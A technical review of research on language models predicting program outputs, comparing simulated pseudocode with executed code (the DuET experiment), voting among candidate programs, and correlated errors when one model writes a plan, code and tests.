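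The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the error rate is constant. Models generally did better when given all their earlier transitions than when given only the rules and the current tape, perhaps because the earlier transitions served as worked examples. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 transitions, both with the full history. GPT-5.4 did worse on long runs than the older GPT-5.2.

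### Ordinary programs and the number of decisions

In ordinary Python functions, accuracy falls more slowly than simple compounding would suggest. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked 14 models to predict the outputs of short functions from a benchmark called CRUXEval. They counted the decisions in each real run, such as whether a loop should continue or whether the condition of an `if` is true. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell as follows:

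| Decisions in the run | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 58.5 |
| 2–3 | 55.5 |
| 8–10 | 48.5 |
| 16–27 | 44.8 |
| 28–613 | 33.7 |

The measured accuracy in the last row is more than half of that in the first. If each decision carried an independent 5% risk of error, the 27 additional decisions would have cut accuracy to a quarter. Many errors must have had causes other than the number of decisions, since the models already failed on about 40% of the simplest runs. Shortcuts through loops may also have helped the models on the longer runs.

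Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as its accuracy did not fall with more decisions. Its correct answers even tended to involve more decisions than its wrong ones, an effect that Spiess and colleagues found surprisingly strong. However, it was right about 99.3% of the time, which leaves only around 50 mistakes to analyse. It clearly handles short functions well, including ones with many loop iterations, but so few errors provide little evidence of how it would handle longer programs.

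Spiess and colleagues also tested whether high scores stayed high after small changes. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions, and in a separate test they renamed the variables and functions, which doesn't change what the code does.

| Model | Original inputs (%) | New inputs (%) | Functions with every prediction right (%) | Renamed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 75.8 |
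| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly on the original benchmark but did much worse on the same functions with other inputs. The smaller GPT-5 Nano's score changed much less. The 11 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored far lower on the original benchmark, at 12% to 67%, but their scores changed little with the new inputs.

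The table also shows that errors cluster by function. If GPT-5.2's mistakes on the new inputs had been independent, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of functions, but it did so for 56%. Simulating the same program on several inputs therefore gives a tester less assurance than the number of inputs suggests.

Memorisation may explain part of GPT-5.2's drop, because CRUXEval had been public since 2024. The set-up may also have contributed. Spiess and colleagues used each provider's default settings and told models in the prompt to give no extra information. If the defaults allowed GPT-5.2 little hidden reasoning, it had to state the output almost at once instead of tracing the function.

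The models also often failed to predict crashes when given the standard prompt, which did not mention that a function could stop with an error. On the new inputs that caused errors, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in only 15% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. They usually predicted an ordinary output instead. After the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, the scores rose to 81% and 98%.

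When the prompt asked GPT-5.2 to consider both errors and data types, its accuracy on runs without errors fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, partly because it began predicting errors that did not occur. It also lost its advantage on the original inputs, scoring 76.2% on those and 76.0% on the new ones. The 99% score therefore depended on the exact wording of the prompt as well as on the inputs, which fits the memorisation explanation.

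### Whole traces

A model can predict a program's final output correctly but get the trace wrong, and whole traces are much harder to predict. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) introduced TraceEval, a test with 1,050 programs in 14 languages. The programs contain extra lines that report events as they run, such as a variable changing or a branch being taken, and the model has to predict the complete trace of these events. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without tools, predicted the trace exactly in 5.6% of cases. It scored 30.8% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for pairs of neighbouring lines that also occur in the real trace.

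These scores are not typical of everyday code. Gupta and colleagues chose the 75 hardest programs in each language, based on weaker models' results, and a trace can have up to 300 reported events. Because scoring requires an exact match, a single wrong event fails the whole answer. The researchers did remove programs whose behaviour a reader could not predict and those that needed heavy computation. The scores are therefore a good reason for caution about long traces, but a poor estimate of how often a model would misread a ten-line function.

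The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, date from March and April 2026. Later models probably make fewer mistakes, and even small improvements matter because errors compound. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model simulate about ten times as many steps with the same overall chance of success.

### Training models on real traces

Models simulate programs considerably better when they learn from real program runs. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) ran about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 solutions to programming contest problems, and recorded how the variables changed. A language model then rewrote each recording as an explanation in ordinary language, and the researchers trained other models on the explanations that ended in the correct output.

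Training on explanations of program runs raised the CRUXEval score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, from 37.5% to 68.0%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 75.5%. The comparison models were trained on the same general reasoning data but without these explanations, so the gain comes from the explanations.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its predicted output matched the real one. They applied this to CWM, an open-weight coding model from Meta, while also training it to solve contest problems. CWM's accuracy at predicting the outputs of its own solutions to one set of contest problems rose from 57.7% to 80.2%.

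A trained model can use its predictions to correct its code. It writes a program, simulates it on the example tests that come with the problem, and compares the predicted outputs with the expected ones. It then submits the program or rewrites it, for up to ten rounds. The simulation happens in a separate prompt that contains only the program and the test input, because a model that can see the problem or the expected output might report what the program should return rather than what it does return.

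The table gives the share of contest problems solved, in percent, on two sets of just under 300 problems each:

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Trained on contest problems, no feedback | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained with feedback, simulated test runs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Trained with feedback, real test runs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulated test runs gave about half the benefit of real ones. On CodeContests, the model turned a failing program into a passing one in 10.4% of cases and broke a passing one in 5.0%. Real runs were better on both sets, and short contest programs take little compute to run. Maimon and colleagues see more use for simulation where running code is slow or impossible, for example because required software is missing.

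Without the training, the same procedure lowered the share of problems Qwen3-32B solved by 10.6 percentage points on CodeContests and 20.1 on LiveCodeBench, and it also lowered the performance of CWM as released. The researchers found that the models often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback. Asking a model without this training to simulate its code and fix any problems may therefore make the code worse.

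The accuracy figures are limited evidence of how well the models would detect bugs. For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only programs that solved their problems, so a model could earn rewards partly by inferring what a program was meant to return. They included faulty programs in testing, but the published accuracy combines these with correct ones. A model could therefore score well overall and still be weak on the faulty programs, which a tester most needs it to simulate accurately.

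### Imagined and real test runs

*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) gives an example of a model judging a faulty program to be correct. The task is to rotate a list to the right, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 1, 2, but the program rotates it to the left and returns 2, 3, 1. The model traced the program without running it and concluded that the output matched the expected one. Running the program exposed the error immediately.

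SolidCoder adds real test runs to CodeSIM, an earlier system in which a model simulates its plan before coding and simulates its code when debugging. Lee and Huang compared the two systems on 165 contest problems from CodeContests. SolidCoder raised the share solved from 72.7% to 77.0% with GPT-4o, from 87.9% to 92.1% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 95.2% to 98.2% with Grok-4.1-Fast. SolidCoder also looks for edge cases before planning and keeps every test that a program has failed, so the gain cannot be attributed to real execution alone.

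A system needs a way to recognise wrong outputs for its tests to be useful. When CodeSIM's developers had the model write additional tests with exact expected outputs, their results fell by 9.3 points. SolidCoder's tests check general properties instead. In the example above, the output must have the same length as the input and contain the same elements. Such tests are easier to get right but weaker, since the faulty program would pass both checks.

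Lee and Huang then removed or replaced one part of SolidCoder at a time, using GPT-4o on the same 165 problems:

| Version | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77.0 |
| The model imagines the test runs | 69.1 |
| Real test runs, but only crashes count as failures | 65.4 |
| No simulation of the code before the test runs | 64.0 |

Replacing real program runs with ones the model imagined lowered the score by 7.9 points, or about 13 problems. This is the study's cleanest comparison of the two, but it covers only one older model and one benchmark.

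SolidCoder also has the model trace its new program once and repair any bugs it finds before any tests run. Removing this step lowered the score by 13.0 points, so an unreliable simulation can evidently still find bugs, provided that real test runs follow. The version that ran its tests but detected only crashes scored slightly lower than the one that simulated them, because a program with a wrong index often returns a wrong answer without crashing.

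## The DuET experiment, which ran pseudocode and code side by side

A model that simulates a program usually does worse than Python running the same program. But if the program has a wrong index, Python will return a wrong answer. Simulating pseudocode might come closer to the right answer in such cases, even if the model makes occasional mistakes. Han and colleagues tested this with a system called DuET, which runs code, simulates pseudocode and takes a vote on the answers. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of the claim that pseudocode tolerates errors better than code.

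### Predicting outputs by running code

DuET's task is test output prediction, in which the model must work out the correct output for a test input i from the problem description d.

One approach is to have the model write a program and run it. Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, found that models' tests for hard problems failed mostly because the expected outputs were wrong, not because the inputs were unsuitable. Their system, TestChain, therefore uses one prompt to produce test inputs and another to work out the output for each input. The second prompt has the model write short pieces of Python, see what they return and settle on an output within five rounds. On 39 hard LeetCode problems, this raised the share of correct tests from 57.95% to 71.79% with GPT-4.

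TestChain had no public version, so Han and colleagues built a simpler one that writes a whole program at once and runs it. The direct execution scores below come from their version.

### The two paths and the vote

Both of DuET's paths begin with pseudocode, which the model writes from the problem description. On the direct path, the model translates the pseudocode into Python, and an interpreter runs it. On the other path, the model simulates the pseudocode on the test input. In symbols, with p and t again standing for writing and translating the pseudocode, e for running code and ê for the model's simulation:

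```
direct execution      = e(t(p(d)), i)
simulated pseudocode  = ê(d, p(d), i)
```

Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns running averages. For the list 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct output is 2, 3, 4, 5. The pseudocode averages all the values up to each position, and the simulation returns this output. The Python program keeps a correct running total but always divides it by the length of the whole list, so it returns 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5.

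DuET collects ten outputs from each path, and the pseudocode varies between attempts. The final answer is the output with the most votes. Each output normally counts as one vote, but if all the valid outputs from one path agree, each counts as two. In an invented example, each path has five votes on the earlier window task. The list is 4, 1, 2, 7, and the right answer is 9, but three of the five programs skip the last number.

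| Path | Outputs | Weight | Points for 5 | Points for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Simulated pseudocode | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | | 3 | 12 |

The answer 9 would have won without the extra weight, by 7 votes to 3. Doubling can change the winner only when one path has fewer valid outputs than the other, for instance because some of its programs crashed. When both paths have five, a unanimous path gives its answer five votes and a divided path can give a rival at most four, so the unanimous answer wins anyway. But if three programs crashed and the other two returned 9, their doubled votes would beat three votes for 8 from the other path. This explains why the weighting had little effect in the experiments, where it raised the scores of two models by less than a point each and left the other four unchanged.

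Under another rule, which may matter more, DuET falls back on a plain prediction when the simulations disagree. The model makes this prediction from the problem and the input, without any pseudocode. DuET therefore combines three methods, although its name and diagrams show two.

### The overall result

The main test ran GPT-4 Turbo on 442 output prediction problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. DuET scored 81.1%. Han and colleagues describe this as a gain of 13.6 percentage points over the previous best, but that figure compares DuET's 20 votes with single answers from the same model on the public leaderboard. With ten votes each, plain prediction scored 74.2% and direct execution 75.5%. A fairer estimate is a gain of 5.6 points over direct execution, or about 25 problems, though DuET still had twice as many votes.

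### Correct and faulty code

Han and colleagues split the 76 most recent problems by whether the generated code passed all the test inputs, to see where each method did well. The table shows the percentage of outputs that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Code passed every input | Code failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 100 | 39.4 |
| Simulated pseudocode | 86.7 | 53.9 |
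| DuET | 97.3 | 51.1 |

Faulty code still scored 39.4% because code counted as faulty if it failed even one input. Such code, like the window function that skips the last number, could still be right on other inputs. Simulated pseudocode scored below 100% on the problems with correct code because the model made mistakes in the simulation.

These scores imply a break-even point, which Han and colleagues do not calculate. Let q be the share of problems for which the code is fully correct:

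```
direct execution      = 100q  + 39.4(1 − q)
simulated pseudocode  = 86.7q + 53.9(1 − q)
equal when 13.3q = 14.5(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.52
```

Simulating pseudocode is more accurate than running the code only if the code is right on fewer than about 52% of problems. By the same calculation, DuET is more accurate than either method alone when the code is right on between about 21% and 81% of problems. Above that range, the simulations introduce more errors than they correct. Across all 76 problems, direct execution scored 74.3% and simulated pseudocode 69.1%, so running the code was more accurate even with a 2024 model.

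The 14.5-point lead on faulty code also probably overstates how well pseudocode tolerates errors. The split sorts problems by whether direct execution failed, which puts that method at a disadvantage in one group and guarantees it a perfect score in the other. If the model wrote new programs for the same problems, some of the old bugs would not recur, so the new programs would probably score above 39.4% in the faulty group. New bugs would also pull them below 100% in the correct group. Any reasonably accurate method whose mistakes differ from those of the original programs would show a similar pattern. Plain prediction might show this pattern too, but the comparison includes only the two paths and DuET.

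### Pseudocode or a mixture of methods

Han and colleagues also tested the methods separately and in pairs on the full set of 442 problems. Each pair used ten votes from each method. This comparison left out the double weighting, so DuET scores 80.8% here instead of 81.1%.

| Method | Correct outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 74.2 |
| Simulated code | 72.2 |
| Simulated pseudocode | 74.1 |
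| Direct execution | 75.5 |
| Simulated code and simulated pseudocode | 73.6 |
| Direct execution and simulated code | 77.4 |
| Direct execution and simulated pseudocode (DuET) | 80.8 |

Simulating pseudocode scored 1.9 points higher than simulating code, a difference of about eight problems, but it was no better than predicting the answer without pseudocode. If tolerance of errors were enough to produce DuET's gain, simulating pseudocode alone should have beaten plain prediction.

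Combining methods seems to matter more. A faulty program in the window task returns 5, while a slip in simulation might give 8. When the methods make different mistakes, the wrong votes split across several answers, so the right answer can win even if each method is often wrong. Extra votes alone do not explain the gain, since the pair of simulated methods also had 20 votes and scored only 73.6%. Direct execution gained more from simulated pseudocode than from simulated code, perhaps because a model that simulates faulty code accurately will repeat the code's errors.

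Results from other models on the 76 recent problems point the same way:

| Model | Plain prediction (%) | Simulated pseudocode (%) | Direct execution (%) | DuET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4 | 69.1 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| Mistral Large | 59.2 | 46.3 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 34.4 | 46.3 | 53.3 |

DuET beat the best single method by about seven or eight points for each of these models. The result is most striking for Mistral Large. Both of its paths did worse than plain prediction when used alone, and simulated pseudocode was 12.9 points worse, yet DuET beat plain prediction by 7.9 points.

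Nobody paired direct execution with plain prediction, which leaves open whether DuET needs the pseudocode. Plain prediction scored as well as simulated pseudocode in the main test and, like it, does not inherit bugs from a program. If pairing it with direct execution also reached about 80%, the pseudocode would be unnecessary. DuET's fallback rule already uses some plain predictions, so part of its gain may come from them.

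### What the simulator sees

It is also uncertain how closely the model follows the pseudocode. Its prompt contains the problem description as well, and asks for the output that the input should produce "on the provided problem". The model may therefore solve the problem afresh and use the pseudocode as a hint, or ignore it. (Maimon and colleagues withheld the problem from their simulator to prevent this.)

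In the earlier array-sorting example, the pseudocode didn't specify the order in which to put the sorted values back, but the simulation went from left to right and got the right answer. Han and colleagues take this as the model inferring what the pseudocode implied. However, the model could also have inferred the order from the problem description, which called for the smallest array in dictionary order.

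The pseudocode in their other example, about deleting digits until 25 divides the number, contains a mistake that they appear to have overlooked. It works for the string 2245047, but when it finds no suitable ending, it returns the length of the string minus one. For the string "1", it therefore returns zero deletions, although 25 does not divide 1. The right answer is one deletion, which leaves 0 under the problem's rules. A model that followed the pseudocode exactly would get this input wrong. If it instead went back to the problem description and got the input right, the experiment would count this as a success for pseudocode.

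Researchers could test whether a model follows the pseudocode by giving it the correct description with deliberately altered pseudocode and checking which one the output matches. Until someone does this, the scores show how well models predict outputs with pseudocode in the prompt, which is not quite the same as how well they execute the pseudocode.

### Long runs, hard inputs and the level of detail

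Han and colleagues grouped the recent problems by the number of steps the program took, counting each executed line as one step. Up to about 100 steps, simulated pseudocode often did better than direct execution. On longer runs it fell behind, as one would expect if slips accumulate. The window function executes three or four lines for each number it adds, so it would reach 100 steps on a list of about 30 numbers. The crossover is only a rough guide, because it comes from one 2024 model and from 76 problems, which leave few cases at each length.

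They expected pseudocode to help most on hard inputs, but the result depended on what "hard" meant. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest group under two definitions:

| How they defined difficulty | Simulated pseudocode (%) | Direct execution (%) | DuET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few of GPT-4 Turbo's programs returned the right output | 41.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| LiveCodeBench rated the problem as hard | 27.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |

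Han and colleagues prefer the definition based on GPT-4 Turbo's programs, because a hard problem can have easy inputs. This is fair, but the definition selects inputs on which generated code tends to fail, which biases the comparison against direct execution. The 41.2% is also higher than the 35.1% that simulated pseudocode scored on easy inputs, which suggests that the groups were too small or unusual to support a strong conclusion.

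The level of detail in the pseudocode made a difference, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers varied the detail and also asked the model either to simulate every step or to reason in just three steps:

| Pseudocode | Every step (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, close to code | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| Abstract | 25.1 | 35.0 |

Abstract pseudocode produced both the best score and the worst, so the results don't quite support Han and colleagues' conclusion that more abstract pseudocode is consistently better than detailed pseudocode. A likely reason is that very abstract pseudocode has few explicit steps to simulate, so a model told to work step by step has to invent them. Detailed pseudocode spells the steps out but brings back the index arithmetic that pseudocode usually avoids.

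### Choosing among candidate programs

Predicted outputs can help a system choose between programs. A model can write many candidates for one problem, and the system can run them on test inputs and prefer those that return the predicted outputs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write both the candidate programs and the tests. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A pair of programs that pass the same three tests scores 6, and a lone program that passes four scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the pair. The method relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing with one another.

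Han and colleagues kept this approach but produced the expected outputs differently. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 candidates for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, and CodeT supplied five test inputs per problem. DuET had five votes per path here, so its total of ten matched that of the other methods. The table gives the share of problems for which the top-ranked program, or at least one of the top ten, was correct.

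| Source of the expected outputs | Top program correct (%) | One of the top ten correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no ranking | 33.9 | 73.3 |
| CodeT | 54.2 | 74.3 |
| Direct execution | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| Simulated pseudocode | 55.9 | 75.1 |
| DuET | 57.4 | 75.1 |

Direct execution predicted outputs better than pseudocode execution but ranked programs less well. Its ranking was still a large improvement over no ranking, but it placed so many correct programs low on the list that the top ten included a correct program less often than a random ten would.

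Han and colleagues suggest a reason, which they call the zero-advantage problem. Direct execution takes its expected outputs from programs by the same model, and these tend to contain the same bugs as the candidates. Suppose 12 of 20 programs for the window task skip the last number. If the programs that supply the expected output have this bug at a similar rate, the majority output for 4, 1, 2, 7 will be 5. The test then passes the 12 faulty programs and rejects the eight correct ones. If most programs were correct, the majority output would be 9, but a program picked at random would probably be correct too.

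The name comes from a form of reinforcement learning that scores each of a model's answers against the average for its group. When all the answers earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing. The analogy is loose, because a test that ranks faulty programs above correct ones is harmful, not just uninformative. The explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the table, where simulated pseudocode alone almost matched DuET. The pseudocode's predictions do not come from running code, so they are less likely to repeat the candidates' implementation errors, although a mistaken method can still affect both.

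### Other evidence on ranking by outputs

Chen and colleagues found the same ranking in 2022. A random candidate from an early OpenAI coding model was correct 47.0% of the time on HumanEval. Picking from the largest group of candidates with identical outputs raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT, which also used predicted outputs, reached 65.8%.

Voting among candidate programs can still work well. Launer and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 30.8% to 41.2% by comparing the outputs of 64 programs per problem. Picking a correct program whenever the 64 included one would have scored 48.9%, so voting achieved more than half of the possible gain. However, they had good test inputs because they took them from the benchmark.

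*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that beat CodeT without predicting any outputs. The method first discards candidates that fail the worked examples in the problem description. It then uses symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make two programs behave differently. If it finds no difference within the time limit, it puts the programs in the same group, and it picks from the largest group. With ten candidates by Llama-3.1-8B on LiveCodeBench, its choice was correct for 25.6% of problems, compared with 18.0% for CodeT and 12.7% for a random candidate. No method could have exceeded 27.4%, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

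The worked examples probably matter to this result because their outputs come from the people who set the problem. Checking programs against these examples can remove a large group of faulty ones before that group wins the vote. Candidates' outputs are therefore a poor guide to correctness mainly when nothing independent of the model has filtered the candidates first.

Voting adds little when a model is usually right. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) sampled 50 programs per problem from Gemini models and grouped them by their outputs. On average, between 38 and 48 of the 50 behaved identically. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, Gemini 3 Flash at its medium reasoning setting scored 92.6% when they took the first valid program and 91.8% when they picked from the largest group. The remaining selection errors occurred when some programs behaved correctly but were not in the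 largest group.

DuET's gains also shrank in such conditions. With Llama-3.1-70B on HumanEval, it scored 85.1% against 84.7% for CodeT. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries, DuET raised the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 24.0% without ranking to 25.3%. On DevEval, which uses functions from larger software projects, DuET came first or second in every subject area. But that test covered only the 367 of 1,825 problems for which Llama-3.1-8B had written both correct and incorrect candidates, so it shows how well DuET ranks mixed candidates but not how much it would help overall.

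### Newer models and replication

DuET appeared in April 2026, but nearly all its results come from models released in 2024, because the benchmark for output prediction had not kept up with newer models. The test problems are also short. Leading models now write much better code and simulate short functions far more accurately, so neither the 52% break-even nor the 100-step crossover is likely to hold for them. If models' code improves faster than their simulation, direct execution will be the better choice more often. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

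Small models still often predict the wrong output. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared two small models' predictions with the outputs of three human-written programs that had passed the contest's own tests, counting only inputs on which the three programs agreed. On their external set of problems, the predictions matched for 27.8% of inputs with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 50.1% with Qwen3.5-9B, which had its thinking mode off. Both models predicted outputs directly, without pseudocode or execution.

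Liang and colleagues also found that test inputs can be invalid, and DuET's vote does not check for this. In the window task, an input with k larger than the list's length has no defined answer, but a program may return one anyway and a simulation may produce the same one. They had two reviewers judge a sample of inputs on which accepted programs had crashed or disagreed, and both reviewers called the input invalid in an estimated 94% of cases.

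### Using the predictions to check a program

DuET predicts what correct code should output, while the simulation experiments with CRUXEval test predictions of what a given program actually produces. DuET's predictions are useful for checking a particular program only if they expose bugs without too many false alarms.

The split by code correctness gives a rough idea of how this would work, though the arithmetic is again not in the paper. When the code was correct, the simulation gave a wrong answer in 13.3% of cases, and each of these would be a false alarm. When the code was faulty, the simulation was right in 53.9% of cases and the code in 39.4%. The simulation was therefore right where the code was wrong in between 14.5% and 53.9% of cases. The lower limit assumes that the simulation was right every time the code was, and the upper limit assumes that the two were never right together.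 The true figure depends on how often they fail on the same inputs.

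## When the plan, the code and the tests share one mistake

A second description of a program is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose there are 1,000 bugs and two checks that each miss 100 of them. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 10 of the 100 bugs that the first missed, so 1% of all bugs get past both. If they miss the same bugs, all 100 get past both.

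```
missed by both = missed by the first × share of those the second also misses
```

If two independent checks each miss 10% of bugs, the second misses 10% of the bugs that got past the first, so 1% of all bugs get past both. If the second instead misses 50% of the bugs that got past the first, 5% get past both, five times as many. If the checks are identical, the second misses every bug the first missed, and 10% get past both.

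When one model writes the plan, the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misreading in all three. In the window task, a model might take "k neighbouring numbers" to mean any k numbers. Its plan and code would both add the k largest numbers in the list, and its test would expect 11 instead of 9 for the list 4, 1, 2, 7. The test would pass, and comparing the plan with the code would reveal no difference.

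### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption.

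They had 27 students at two American universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, all from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

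Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

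About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmers had made the same incomplete analysis, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions of a program used together may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately.

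In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Of 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake in different programming languages. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

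Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore seems to have removed most individual mistakes but not the shared one.

### How often models make the same errors

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured shared failures across twelve models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both programs failed and compared that count with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures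 than expected by chance, and 71.8% did on edge cases.

Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but overlap reduces the benefit of voting whatever its cause. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

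Two programs that fail the same test may return different wrong outputs, so identical mistakes are easier to count on multiple-choice questions. On one set of these questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which may weaken checks that combine the best models.

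Code allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so identical mistakes may be rarer. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, had two small models each write six programs per problem for a set of easy problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five made the same mistake and behaved identically in 31% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When each model contributed three of the six programs, this happened in 6% of cases.

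### Thirty data-processing tasks

Shared mistakes are especially hard to notice when a model also writes the tests for its own code. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this with 30 tasks from TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of database queries about retail sales. They described each query in words, including the tables to combine, the rows to keep, the calculations and the columns to return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a plan, a program and a set of tests. The researchers used the original query's output as the reference and did not show it to the model.

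They compared three pipelines:

- Frozen One-Pass: the model writes the plan, code and tests once.
- Test-Guided Revision: the model sees which tests failed and may revise the program up to twice. The plan stays fixed, and the model may make only minor repairs to the tests.
- PlanAudit-Guided Revision: the model lists the obligations in the request, which are individual requirements such as a filter or a calculation. It checks whether the plan, code and tests cover each one, and may then revise all three up to twice.

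To score the results, Liu and colleagues made a separate list of 334 obligations, 8 to 12 per task, from the original queries, the requests and the expected columns. After the runs, they judged how well each plan, program and set of tests met the obligations.

| | One-Pass | Test-Guided | PlanAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests | 22 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Programs that matched the reference output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
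| Mean plan score (%) | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| Mean code score (%) | 76.7 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| Mean test coverage of obligations (%) | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.7 |

By this standard, every program that passed its tests was a false pass. The audit improved the tests on 11 tasks but the code on only three.

Liu and colleagues call it interpretive lock-in when a missed or mistaken requirement persists in the plan, code and tests even after revision. In one task, the program used the list price of a single item where the query used the price of the whole order line, and all ten tests passed. The researchers later regenerated this task and nine others. The audit then repaired the test data but kept the wrong price, because the test data gave the same ratios with either price. In another task, revision made the program worse by changing how it joined two tables, so that it dropped rows without a match, but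 all 21 tests still passed.

### What the plans, code and tests missed

Among the programs that passed their tests, Liu and colleagues found 39 violated obligations after One-Pass and 52 after PlanAudit. More programs passed after PlanAudit, so the higher count is not evidence that the audit added errors.

| Why the tests passed anyway | One-Pass | PlanAudit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan had the requirement, but the code ignored it and no test checked it | 13 (33%) | 17 (33%) |
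| The tests checked only part of the requirement | 10 (26%) | 13 (25%) |
| The tests took the expected columns from the program itself | 9 (23%) | 11 (21%) |
| The requirement was missing from plan and tests alike | 6 (15%) | 7 (13%) |
| The test data gave the same result for right and wrong code | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| The tests repeated the program's wrong logic | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |

If a requirement is missing from both the plan and the tests, comparing them with the code won't reveal the omission. Someone has to go back to the request or ask the user. But in a third of cases the plan was right and the code departed from it, so comparing the two could have exposed the error. It might have exposed some of the other errors too, since most of the remaining categories describe only what was wrong with the tests, not whether the code followed the plan.

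PlanAudit checked the plan and the code against the same list of obligations, yet 17 violations of this kind remained. This may be because the model was auditing its own work. The pipeline also stopped revising as soon as the tests passed, even if the code still did not follow part of the plan.

### Strict matching and other limits

The programs were better than the lack of any match suggests. A match required the same column names, number types and column order as the reference, and the request did not specify all of these. In one task, the tests expected a column called `total_sales`, but the reference called it `sum(sales)`, which the model could hardly have guessed. After PlanAudit, 18 programs failed mainly on a column name or numerical precision that the request did not specify, 11 failed mainly on a requirement that it did imply, and one crashed.

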